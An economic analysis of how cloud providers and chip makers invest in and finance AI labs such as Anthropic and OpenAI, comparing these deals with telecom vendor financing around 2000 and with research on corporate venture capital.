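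The compute shortage of 2026 fits the expensive case. As with Nvidia's chips, other customers would probably have taken most of what the labs bought, so an investment that year brought a cloud company little extra profit on immediate sales. In May, Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) suggested that a shortage of compute might explain Anthropic's growing commitments. Rijo reports that the company's costly short-notice purchases of compute helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss. In late October, Microsoft told investors that some of the capacity it rents from others was arriving later than planned, according to Sean.

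Anthropic's contracts run well into the 2030s, and the cloud companies have not yet built much of the capacity they will need for them. If they have time to build for every paying customer, they won't have to turn anyone away to make these later sales, so the cost of the shares falls back towards $6 billion. The contracts are also worth most to the supplier if the shortage turns into a glut, because the lab must keep paying after other customers stop.

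A glut of computing capacity could make investing even cheaper. Suppose $4 billion of the $6 billion cost went on buildings and chips that the company already owns. If these would otherwise stand idle, supplying the lab costs only the remaining $2 billion, mostly for electricity and staff. The company could then gain by accepting shares worth only $3 billion for compute priced at $10 billion. This weakens the claim that strategic money fails in a downturn, because a cloud company short of cash could still support a lab with machines it had no other use for. The lab would still need cash from someone else for salaries and its other suppliers.

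The FTC quotes internal documents in which one cloud company reasoned that its deal carried little risk, partly because it could sell the computing capacity to others or use it internally if its partner ran out of money. This is a good safeguard while compute is scarce, but it would be much weaker in a slump that ruined several labs at once.

### Credits, duties to spend, and separate contracts

The simplest way for a cloud company to invest compute is to give a lab credits instead of cash. The lab can use the credits to pay its bill with that company, but not to pay salaries or buy a rival's cloud services. If the lab fails early, the investor keeps the unused capacity.

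Microsoft's early investments in OpenAI worked partly this way. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and became the lab's exclusive cloud provider. It then built OpenAI a dedicated supercomputer, which it described in 2020 as one of the five largest publicly disclosed in the world. Press reports in 2023 said that much of its next, far larger investment took the form of computing. By October 2024 Microsoft had put in $13.75 billion, according to public reports that the FTC collected.

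An investor can instead pay cash and require the lab to spend some of it on the investor's cloud. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Google invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic over the same period, and Anthropic committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud.

A duty to spend money with an investor affects where a lab buys only if it exceeds what the lab would have spent there anyway. If Anthropic had already planned to buy $5 billion of compute from Amazon, a promise to spend $4 billion there would not have changed its purchases. It could have paid for the compute from its existing budget and used Amazon's cash for salaries.

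The largest recent deals combine an investment with a separate purchase contract, which may be many times larger. Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic from late 2024, when it also became the lab's main training partner. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon then made two share purchases of $5 billion each in the second quarter of 2026. In April Anthropic signed the ten-year contract worth at least $110 billion. Google also bought about $10 billion of shares, under an agreement signed in March 2026, the same month Anthropic signed a new cloud contract with it.

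A lab can sign this kind of purchase contract without receiving new investment from the cloud company. In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a more conventional company, it promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, a right that had replaced full exclusivity in January 2025. In effect, Microsoft exchanged some control over where OpenAI bought compute for guaranteed sales. The two companies loosened their agreement again in April 2026, allowing OpenAI to sell its products through other clouds.

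OpenAI used its new freedom within days, signing a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025. The following February, Amazon agreed to its mostly conditional $50 billion investment, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to the contract. Amazon had won the first $38 billion without investing in OpenAI. It may have needed to invest to win the additional $100 billion, since the companies announced the investment and the larger contract together. But OpenAI's need for compute was growing quickly, and it might have bought more from Amazon anyway.

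### What Anthropic owes the cloud companies

Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus as Lichtenberg quotes it. A contract with Microsoft adds at least $44.9 billion by June 2033. Spread evenly, the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year.

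The promises have grown much faster than the investments.

| | Invested, $bn | Promised cloud spending, $bn | Promised per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2023 deal | 4 | 4 | $1.00 |
| Google, 2023 deals | 2.55 | at least 3 | $1.18 |
| Amazon, by November 2026 | 18 | at least 110 | $6.11 |
| Google, by November 2026 | 33 | at least 121.3 | $3.68 |

In 2023, Amazon's investment could have covered everything Anthropic had committed to spend. Now Amazon's money could cover at most 16% of the minimum bill, and Google's at most 27%. The actual shares are lower because Anthropic had spent some of the money before these contracts began. Most of the payments will have to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors, so "circular" fits the 2023 deals better than the 2026 ones.

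The totals also overstate the contracts' value, since much of the money will arrive years from now. Discounted at 10% a year, ten yearly payments of $11 billion to Amazon are worth about $68 billion today. At the 40% margin in the earlier example, the profit would be worth about $27 billion, which is still more than Amazon has invested. If the investment had secured two-thirds of the contract, Amazon would break even if its shares in the lab were worthless. Neither the margin nor the portion of the contract secured by the investment is known. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out prices for Google's chips, among other terms, in the contracts it published, so outsiders cannot calculate the suppliers' margins.

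The cloud companies' fees for reselling Claude have become more important too. Lichtenberg reports that these resales brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, but 44% between January and September 2026. A shortage of compute doesn't remove this benefit as it does the gain from extra cloud sales, though a cloud company could presumably resell Claude without owning part of Anthropic.

The full size of the Google commitment is uncertain. In May, Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) relayed a report of a $200 billion, five-year deal that would make up more than 40% of Google's cloud backlog. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the two figures may not cover the same agreements. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, but leaves this estimate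 out of its table of commitments. Google is only one of the companies that will supply that capacity.

If Anthropic spends less than it promised Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. It can leave its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Amazon also has an unusual protection for the $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic that it still holds. When these fall due, Amazon can keep payments that it would otherwise owe Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

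Anthropic's own customers have committed to spend far less. Many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. The company told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

These contracts could prolong the race no matter who owns the shares. In the earlier war of attrition, a lab had more reason to stay in when a backer covered $6 billion of its $10 billion yearly cost. A lab that must pay a cloud company that $6 billion whether or not it competes has the same incentive, because quitting would save it only $4 billion. It could still slow down without wasting its machines if it used them to serve customers instead of training new models, but only while customers wanted the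 extra capacity.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is much easier to cancel. It covers up to $120.5 billion of spending into 2029, but after initial periods that end in early 2027, either company can end it with 90 days' notice. Perhaps cloud companies can demand firmer commitments because they also invest. But SpaceX also has a reason to want the right to cancel, since it may need the machines for xAI, its own lab.

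### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The FTC staff study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. In January 2024 the agency ordered the five companies to provide documents, and the staff published their findings a year later. By then the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two labs, according to the FTC.

The partnerships required the labs to spend a large portion of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff called this circular spending and suggested that it might reduce how much an investor could lose. One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract. But the documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. The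 documents are better evidence of a side benefit than public statements, because the companies wrote them for their own use. The staff did not show that any company had accepted a poor return on its shares to gain cloud sales.

The investors' rights varied from deal to deal. At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. At least one effectively prevented the lab from releasing a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Cloud companies could also see confidential financial information, and one described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. Such information could help a cloud company decide where to build data centres and what chips to design, so it is a side benefit of investing even if the investment doesn't lead the lab to buy more compute.

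The staff warned that the deals might make it harder for labs to change suppliers and for other developers to get compute. Two of the five commissioners objected to that part of the study. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, voted to publish the findings but argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry. He told readers to skip the section on possible effects or read it "with tremendous skepticism". The objection has some force, since the staff themselves said that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the scope of their work.

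Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days later. By August, the law firm Troutman was calling the study's significance uncertain in its *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025). Britain's competition authority had already closed its inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to Lichtenberg, Lina Khan, who chaired the agency when the study began, said in November 2026 that the investors' stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

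Securities law has since revealed more about these contracts than competition law did. Capefearadvisors reports that when SpaceX was preparing to go public, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether the company had considered filing its compute agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic then had to describe its own commitments when it listed. If OpenAI goes public, its contracts may become clearer in the same way.

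### Whether the money buys more compute

A cloud company's investment adds to a lab's compute only if the lab couldn't have found the money elsewhere and there are machines to buy. At first, Anthropic seems to have been limited more by money than by the supply of machines. According to Zinner, compute and infrastructure cost it about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, so even if it had spent all its revenue on them, investors would have had to pay for about half. Some of Amazon's early $8 billion probably paid for compute that Anthropic would otherwise have gone without.

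By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. It had a large cash reserve, so it could afford more compute, and it was paying extra to get it quickly. Google's $10 billion investment in November therefore probably did little to increase how much compute Anthropic could buy that year.

A cloud company can still help its partner in a shortage by serving it ahead of other customers. The FTC quotes one company writing in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed AI chips for short periods. Another document contains a complaint that a few large customers were taking a disproportionate share of scarce chips at steep discounts. These documents don't prove that a partner lab took the startups' machines, and they date from an earlier shortage. But they suggest how such deals could speed up the race without adding to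 the world's compute, by moving machines from smaller developers to the frontier labs.

Anthropic's investors have not been able to supply all the compute it wants. In a statement published by GIC, Anthropic said it had recently signed agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity, with Google and Broadcom for another five, and with SpaceX for access to two existing data centres. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, more than the combined average yearly minimum it owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft. SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic and owns a competing lab, so Anthropic seems willing to buy from anyone with compute available.

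Investment by a cloud company may have more effect on which chips a lab uses. At least one company in the FTC study saw its partnership as a way to keep a major lab from training only on a competitor's chips. Amazon says its 2026 deal covers current and future generations of Trainium, its own AI chip. Despite these investments, Anthropic still spreads its work across several suppliers' chips.

Long contracts can add to the total supply of computing power over several years, because a cloud company can build with more confidence when a customer has promised to pay. According to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*, Amazon expected to have nearly one gigawatt of its own chips ready by the end of 2026. Most of the five gigawatts in the agreement would have to come later. But a contract can encourage building even if the cloud company doesn't invest in the customer.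 In 2023 Anthropic had little revenue, so its promise to spend $4 billion would have been hard to believe without Amazon's money. By 2026 its sales made much larger promises believable.

OpenAI is still closer to Anthropic's earlier position. According to figures that capefearadvisors cites, OpenAI paid Microsoft roughly $17 billion in 2025, while its revenue was $13.07 billion. Microsoft thus received more in one year than it had invested in the previous six, although the payments may include its share of OpenAI's revenue as well as cloud bills. OpenAI's sales could not have covered the full amount, so other investors' money must have covered part of it. The $15 billion that Amazon committed unconditionally in 2026 is therefore more likely to add to OpenAI's compute than a similar sum would be to add to Anthropic's, unless other investors would have provided the money if Amazon had not.

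## Chip makers that finance their own customers

A cloud company earns its money gradually, as a lab uses its machines, but a chip maker normally wants the full price on delivery, so its customers have to raise a lot of money at once. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have all helped customers raise it. Telephone equipment makers did much the same in the late 1990s and lost billions of dollars when their customers failed.

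### Six ways to finance a buyer

Suppose a lab wants $10 billion of chips that cost $2.5 billion to make, a margin close to Nvidia's. The supplier can buy $10 billion of the lab's shares, and the lab can use that money to pay for the chips. If the lab soon fails, the supplier has made $7.5 billion on the chips and lost $10 billion on the shares. If nobody else wanted the chips, its overall loss is the $2.5 billion it spent making them. In a shortage, it could have sold them to another customer, so it loses the full $10 billion, as a cloud company would.

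Nvidia has financed its customers mostly by buying shares. Osmonbekov reports that its share purchases over nine months of 2026 were nearly twelve times those of a year earlier. Under its first plan for OpenAI, Nvidia would have invested $10 billion for each gigawatt of its systems that OpenAI installed, up to $100 billion. In 2026 it instead committed $30 billion for shares in an ordinary funding round.

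A supplier can also lend a lab the money to buy its chips, which amounts to waiting for payment. The supplier collects interest, and if the lab fails, the supplier has a claim ahead of the shareholders. But it gains nothing extra from the lab's success unless the loan can be converted into shares.

Under a lease, the lab pays rent for chips that someone else owns. If the lab stops paying, the owner can take the chips back and rent them to another customer. The owner is often a separate company set up for the purpose. In January 2026, for example, the investment firm Apollo led $3.5 billion of lending to a company that was buying $5.4 billion of computing equipment, including Nvidia chips, to lease to xAI. Nvidia sold the company those chips and was also a leading investor in it.

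When a chip supplier guarantees a lab's debt, lenders pay for the chips and the supplier receives the full price at once. If the lab later stops paying while it still owes the lenders $8 billion, and the used chips sell for $3 billion, the supplier must pay the remaining $5 billion.

A promise to rent unused capacity works in a similar way, but supports a cloud company's income instead of its debt. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, could not sell to others until April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. This makes lenders more willing to finance CoreWeave's data centres, because Nvidia will pay for machines that would otherwise stand idle. In a glut of computing capacity, Nvidia would have to rent back chips it had already sold while struggling to sell new ones.

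The last method is to give the customer shares in the supplier. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs AMD chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets of up to $600. At that price all the shares would be worth $96 billion. OpenAI has committed to six gigawatts of AMD chips, and James reports in Tom's Hardware that it expected the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026.

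AMD's arrangement is in effect a discount that its existing shareholders pay for by owning a smaller part of the company. It uses none of AMD's cash, so AMD can afford it even in a bad year. But if an AI slump kept AMD's shares below their price targets, OpenAI would not get the shares tied to those targets, however many chips it had installed.

Several of these deals have changed since the companies announced them.

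| Supplier and customer | First plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI | Up to $100bn, tied to ten gigawatts | $30bn committed in a share round; guarantee under discussion in October |
| Nvidia and Anthropic | Up to $10bn of shares | Bought shares alongside the November listing |
| Nvidia and xAI | Shares, and part of a leasing company | xAI now belongs to SpaceX |
| Nvidia and CoreWeave | Promise to rent unused capacity | Runs to 2032; Nvidia bought another $2bn of shares in January |
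| AMD and OpenAI | Up to 160 million AMD shares | OpenAI earns them as it installs chips |
| AMD and Anthropic | Up to $5bn of shares, tied to deliveries | $2.5bn paid |
| Broadcom and Anthropic | Up to $42bn of notes | Available for rent; Broadcom also supports lenders to leasing companies |

Under its deal with Anthropic, AMD was to buy Anthropic shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, but it paid $2.5 billion at the listing without waiting for that. According to Zinner, this payment counts against the first $2.5 billion that deliveries would have released. AMD therefore owes nothing more until deliveries pass that point, and the $2.5 billion no longer gives Anthropic a reason to install the chips.

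Nvidia's possible guarantee for OpenAI's data centre project in Ohio is by far the largest item. *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chips* (2026), from the Austrian magazine trend.at, reported that Nvidia and OpenAI were still negotiating over $250 billion at the start of October.

Some larger figures for Nvidia include its promises to buy from its own suppliers. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* could be read to mean that Nvidia has guaranteed that much of other companies' debt, but it also reports that supply commitments grew by nearly a quarter of a trillion dollars in one quarter. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the total for suppliers and customers together at $540 billion by November. The supply commitments do not help a lab pay for chips.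 In a slump they could make Nvidia less able to help, because it would have to keep paying for parts while its own sales fell.

### Broadcom's notes for Anthropic's rent

Broadcom makes and helps design Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, and Broadcom could lend it up to $42 billion, about a third of the cost, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

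The agreement took effect in March 2026. Each quarter Anthropic can give Broadcom a note in place of some of the rent. Broadcom adds interest of 9% a year, or 2.25% a quarter, to the debt. If Anthropic repays nothing, a note of $1 billion grows after *n* quarters to

$1 billion × 1.0225ⁿ.

$1 billion of notes would grow to $1.09 billion after one year, $1.31 billion after three and $1.56 billion after five. Rijo found that the interest rate rises to 13% for notes issued during a "Breach Period", which would bring the five-year total to $1.90 billion.

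If Anthropic used the full $42 billion in equal amounts over 20 quarters and repaid none of it, it would owe about $52 billion at the end, including $10 billion in interest.

Anthropic has little reason to borrow this way at present. Its listing added about $117 billion to an already large cash reserve. A company with that much cash would normally pay its rent, unless it could earn more than 9% on the money elsewhere. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it did not expect to sell any notes before the listing, and in late November Zinner still described the borrowing as a possibility.

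The notes are more useful as insurance. If a slump drove away other lenders, or led them to ask for 15%, Anthropic could still defer some of its rent at 9%. Broadcom agreed to this in advance, so the help would not depend on its willingness to lend at the time. This partly addresses the worry that suppliers will refuse to help in a downturn, though Broadcom would still need the finances to keep its promise.

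The insurance works better if Anthropic acts before it misses a payment. KSL reports that some defaults could make much of the remaining rent due immediately while limiting Anthropic's right to cover it with notes. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and may have to add more in some circumstances. If those circumstances came with a slump, Anthropic would have to set aside more cash just when it needed it.

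Broadcom can limit its risk by naming another company to provide the financing. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, which would let Broadcom profit if the shares did well. Outsiders can't value that right, because Anthropic blacked out several of the conversion prices. The 9% interest rate is not obviously a favour to Anthropic, because a financial investor might have offered similar terms to a company growing that fast.

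Broadcom has a lot of business to protect. It expected AI chip revenue of about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year, and trend.at puts Anthropic's share at about a third, or $38 billion. Analysts at the bank Mizuho had earlier estimated $42 billion, according to James. So the most Broadcom has promised to lend roughly equals one year of its expected sales to Anthropic.

Competition between suppliers may explain the offer better than any plan to keep Anthropic in the race. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was using a massive amount of its balance sheet and that "Broadcom is having to follow suit". If competition is the reason, much of the financing only changes whose chips a lab uses, though the lab still gets more credit than it would from a supplier with no competitor.

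### Supporting other people's loans

Broadcom has also helped Anthropic borrow from others. In the first of two large deals, investors led by Apollo committed to lend $34.5 billion for more than one gigawatt of TPU systems. The research group Epoch AI explains that a separate equipment company borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay the debt with interest. Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt, and the investors took the risk on the other $4.5 billion.

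Epoch AI sees the unsupported part of the debt as evidence that investors will lend on Anthropic's own credit. But while the sale was under way, Semafor reported that some of the lenders who considered this part, which it put at $4.6 billion, declined because Anthropic had not let them examine its finances closely. Anthropic has since published its accounts, so a similar loan might be easier to sell now, but at the time a supplier backed 87% of the debt.

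Broadcom's support also let the equipment company borrow most of the money at a lower interest rate. If the rate were two percentage points lower on $30 billion, the company would save $600 million in the first year. Because Broadcom would not have lent any of the money itself, a tally of funding by source would count the whole $30 billion as ordinary private debt. Tallies of strategic money can therefore miss much of the support suppliers provide.

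In the second deal, in October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance another leasing company with $63 billion, nearly twice the size of the first deal, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley arranged the first-lien debt, whose lenders have the first claim on the chips. Broadcom supports the chips' residual value (what they are worth later) up to the amount of that debt. Blackstone provides second-lien debt, which the company repays only after the first-lien debt.

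Such support might cost Broadcom nothing in a shortage, when the owner could rent the machines to someone else. But it carries wrong-way risk, because Anthropic is most likely to stop paying when used chips are worth much less.

### The telecom loans

After the United States opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, hundreds of new carriers set out to build networks. Many had little revenue and needed expensive equipment before they could win customers. Suppliers competed for their orders by offering credit.

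Lucent, then the largest American maker of telephone equipment, lent the most. By late 2000 it had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees. Nortel of Canada had promised roughly $3.1 billion and Cisco roughly $2.4 billion. Motorola and Nokia together lent more than $2.7 billion to a single Turkish mobile company, Telsim, which stopped paying in 2001.

Lucent's dealings with Winstar, a carrier that served offices over radio links, show how such lending could go wrong. In October 1998 Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's network. Winstar's revenue in 2000 was only about $760 million. An American appeals court later upheld findings that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not yet need, which helped Lucent meet its sales targets. The loans let Winstar keep building, but some of the money bought equipment that did not help its business.

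Technology shares peaked in March 2000, and later that year new carriers found it very hard to sell bonds. Winstar, one of these carriers, could still borrow from suppliers. In December 2000 the German company Siemens lent it $200 million, and Winstar used about $188 million of that to repay Lucent, an earlier supplier.

Lucent stopped lending to Winstar a few months later, refusing its request for more money at the end of March 2001. By then Lucent's own sales were falling, and it had needed $6.5 billion of bank credit. Winstar filed for bankruptcy on 18 April, owing Lucent about $700 million. The lending had continued for about a year after share prices peaked.

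Over its 2001 and 2002 financial years, Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans, equal to 43% of the $8.1 billion it had promised customers in 2000. The loss rate on money it actually lent was probably higher, because customers never drew the full amount. However, some of the $3.5 billion covered ordinary unpaid bills, so these totals are not enough to calculate an exact loss rate on the loans.

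### How today's suppliers compare

Lucent's promises were large for a company of its size, but some of today's are larger.

| | Promised or invested, $bn | Yearly revenue, $bn | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent, 2000 | 8.1 | about 34 | 24% |
| Broadcom, 2026 | 72 to 135 | 139 | 52% to 97% |
| Nvidia, nine months of share purchases | 58 | 463 | 13% |
| Nvidia with the OpenAI guarantee | 308 | 463 | 67% |

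Revenue is the latest quarter multiplied by four, except for Lucent. For Broadcom it is the forecast for the final quarter of its 2026 financial year. The low Broadcom figure adds the $42 billion of notes to the $30 billion of supported debt. The high figure also adds the whole $63 billion deal, although Broadcom supports only the first-lien part. These are upper limits, because Broadcom would lose the full amount only if Anthropic used every note and repaid nothing, and the chips became worthless.

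Today's suppliers are much more profitable than Lucent was. Lucent earned about $4.8 billion in 1999, its best year, so its promises in 2000 equaled 1.7 years of profit. Broadcom (2026) forecast quarterly revenue of $34.8 billion, about 66% of it operating profit before some costs and taxes. At that rate, its promises to Anthropic equal 0.8 to 1.5 years of profit. Broadcom is better protected than Lucent was, though only slightly at the high estimate. Nvidia's risk depends largely on whether it gives the guarantee. Without it, the $58 billion of share purchases equals about two months of gross profit.

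The customers differ more from each other than the suppliers do. Lucent promised Winstar financing worth about 2.6 times Winstar's yearly revenue. Broadcom's $42 billion of notes is about 0.6 times Anthropic's yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate, and the TPU lease would take about 37% of that revenue. A $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI would be more than six times its yearly revenue of about $40 billion. By this measure, OpenAI is the lab that looks most like the telecom borrowers, though it has far more customers than Winstar ever had.

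The strongest reason to doubt the comparison is that today's labs are short of compute, whereas carriers in 2001 were using only a few percent of the fibre they had laid. But demand for telephone equipment also looked strong while investors were paying for it. Executives claimed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. What end customers pay is a better measure of demand for AI than what labs order. Anthropic's revenue covers most of its spending, while about half of OpenAI's spending still depends on investors.

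AI chips are also worse collateral than fibre-optic cable. Cable can carry traffic for decades, and later owners bought much of it cheaply and put it to use. Chips lose value as better ones appear, so lenders who repossess them after three or four years may find few buyers.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia rejected the comparison with Lucent in a memo to financial analysts in November 2025. It said it did not rely on vendor financing to increase revenue, that customers paid within about 53 days, and that its investments were small compared with its sales.

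The memo's point about size was fair at the time. Nvidia had bought about $5 billion of other companies' shares in nine months, equal to 3% of its revenue of about $148 billion. A year later, the nine-month total was $58.1 billion. Nvidia's revenue in the last of those three quarters was a record $115.8 billion, so its revenue for the whole period was less than $348 billion, and the share purchases equaled at least a sixth of that. Most of Nvidia's sales still go to customers that don't need its money, but the memo's figures for its investments are out of date.

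Prompt payment is evidence that Nvidia differs from Lucent, which waited years for some of its money, but it does not show where the customer got the cash. If Nvidia promises to rent a cloud company's unused machines, the company can use that promise to borrow from a bank and pay Nvidia. Nvidia's accounts would record a prompt payment, even though the sale depended partly on Nvidia's support.

Nvidia earned about 93% of its revenue from data centres in the latest quarter, and an analyst told Osmonbekov that its stakes in AI companies left it "double exposed" to a slump. Lucent was exposed in the same way and had a weaker balance sheet.

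### Did the loans prolong the telecom boom?

Supplier loans probably prolonged the boom for the weakest carriers by some months. Winstar was still borrowing from suppliers in December 2000, when few investors wanted the bonds of companies like it. The effect on the industry as a whole was smaller. Lucent, Nortel and Cisco had promised about $13.6 billion between them, while carriers had raised hundreds of billions from banks, bondholders and shareholders. Those investors paid for most of the excess fibre, and their withdrawal ended the boom.

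The loans also made the collapse worse. Carriers that lasted longer had bought more equipment and owed more when they failed, and the suppliers lost the loans along with the sales. But the bad debts were a modest part of the damage. Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad debts, about an eighth of the $28 billion it lost in those two financial years. Its revenue from the businesses it kept fell from about $29 billion in 2000 to $8.5 billion in 2003, mainly because carriers of every kind had stopped buying.

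Supplier finance therefore did both, though it did more to deepen the companies' losses than to lengthen the boom. Winstar's case supports the first view of strategic money for about a year and the third view after that. Lucent kept funding Winstar when bond investors would not, and stopped when its own business was in trouble. A lab with a supplier as profitable as Nvidia might get more than a year, but OpenAI, which needs such help most, would also need far more money than Winstar did.

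## Whether corporate investors tolerate losses longer than venture funds

Lucent kept lending to Winstar for about a year after telecom shares peaked, but that is only one case. Economists have much more evidence on corporate venture capital, in which an established company invests in young ones, usually through a unit called a venture arm. Hundreds of companies have opened venture arms since the 1960s, so researchers can compare them with independent venture funds, which raise money from outside investors and invest only for a return. Venture arms have been slightly more patient with failing start-ups than independent funds have, but their parent companies have often closed the arms within a few years.

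### How to measure patience

The economist Gustavo Manso argued in 2011 that people trying something new do best with backers who tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. If a backer punishes early failure, people have good reason to stick to methods they already know. In a later laboratory experiment, Manso and Florian Ederer found that the same combination worked best.

*Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* (Tian and Wang, 2014) measures an investor's tolerance for losses by how long, on average, it kept funding ventures that eventually failed. Suppose a fund backed five start-ups, of which two succeeded, and stopped funding the other three after one, two and three years. Its score is two years. Successes don't count because an investor can stop funding a successful company for reasons unrelated to patience, such as selling its shares.

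In a sample limited to companies that went public, those with more tolerant backers were more innovative, especially if they had a high risk of failure. If the same is true of AI labs, a patient backer could help a lab improve its models as well as stay in business.

The measure leaves out the size of the payments, so an investor that makes small payments for three years looks more patient than one that makes large payments for two. An investor also gets no credit for saving a struggling company, because that company then doesn't count as a failure.

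An investor with no failures gets no score, so the score leaves out some of the most cautious investors. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Steer Clear of Corporate Venture Capital Pitfalls* describes a chief executive who asked the head of the company's venture arm about its failure rate. The head proudly replied that it had had none. The article treats this as a sign that the arm was avoiding risk, and advises that at least 30% of the companies a venture arm backs should fail.

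### Two extra months

*Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014) compares how long American corporate venture arms and independent funds kept funding failing ventures between 1980 and 2004. The corporate arms continued for 2.62 years on average and the independent funds for 2.46, a difference of about two months. The medians differed by about four weeks. Among investors with similar experience and specialisation, the gap was larger, at roughly three and a half to four and a half months.

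One possible reason corporate investors tolerate losses longer is that an independent fund normally has to close after ten years, or twelve at most with an extension. A corporate venture arm has no fixed end and can ask its parent for more money. But both kinds of investor typically gave up on a failing company in under three years, so the ten-year limit would mainly have affected investments made late in a fund's life.

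Chemmanur and colleagues also compared the patents of 2,129 companies that went public, 462 of which had at least one corporate investor. The corporate-backed companies produced about 27% more patents than the others in the three years before listing, and about 45% more in the first four years of listing. Differences in investors' patience explained part of this gap. Expertise seems to have mattered too, since the advantage before listing was clear only for companies in the same industry as a corporate backer.

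The corporate-backed companies also lost more money. Two years after listing, their yearly losses averaged 38% of their assets, compared with 15% at similar companies with only independent backers. They spent more on research, at 22% of assets compared with 13%. By the fifth year, the difference in profit margins was no longer statistically significant. So the early losses don't show that corporate investors were supporting hopeless companies, and an investor seeking only returns might have accepted the same losses.

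Corporate venture arms may simply have chosen more inventive companies. To check this, Chemmanur and colleagues matched companies on observable traits and, in a separate test, tracked patents from the first investment onwards. Patents grew faster at companies whose first investor was corporate, though these methods cannot fully rule out better selection. But corporate money brought no clear gain at companies that investors later wrote off. The extra patience may therefore have achieved little at the companies used to measure it.

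### Patience and the fear of admitting failure

Gompers and Lerner (2000), in *The Determinants of Corporate Venture Capital Success*, describe corporate managers who refused to write off failing ventures because failure would damage their reputations. Independent fund managers were often quicker to write them off, because they wanted to spend their limited time on their best companies.

Pay may help explain the difference. Gary Dushnitsky and Zur Shapira examined pay in a 2010 comparison of corporate and independent investors. Managers of independent funds typically receive a fee and 20% of the profits. In a survey from 2000 that Chemmanur and colleagues cite, 68% of corporate venture arms did not share profits this way. Their managers usually received a salary and a bonus that depended on the parent company's results.

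Suppose a manager has $10 million to invest. A new start-up would return $20 million on average, and a failing one would return $8 million. A manager who receives 20% of the fund's profits would expect to earn $2 million by choosing the new start-up, while choosing the failing one would reduce their share by $400,000. A salaried manager would be paid about the same either way, so avoiding an awkward meeting with the boss could be reason enough to keep funding the failing company.

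Fixed pay can also make managers more cautious. A manager who gains little from a big success but could lose their job over a failure may avoid risky start-ups altogether, as the arm with no failures seems to have done. Such a manager could be slow to abandon existing investments and still be reluctant to make risky new ones.

Even with profit sharing, however, independent funds can be slow to abandon failing companies. *Throwing good money after bad?* (Guler, 2007) used fieldwork and investment records to study American venture capital between 1989 and 2004. Funds became less likely to abandon a company as they joined more of its funding rounds, even though their expected returns were falling. Internal politics may have contributed, along with pressure from co-investors and the funds' own backers. This differs from the soft budget constraint, in which paying again makes financial sense once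 the first payment is lost.

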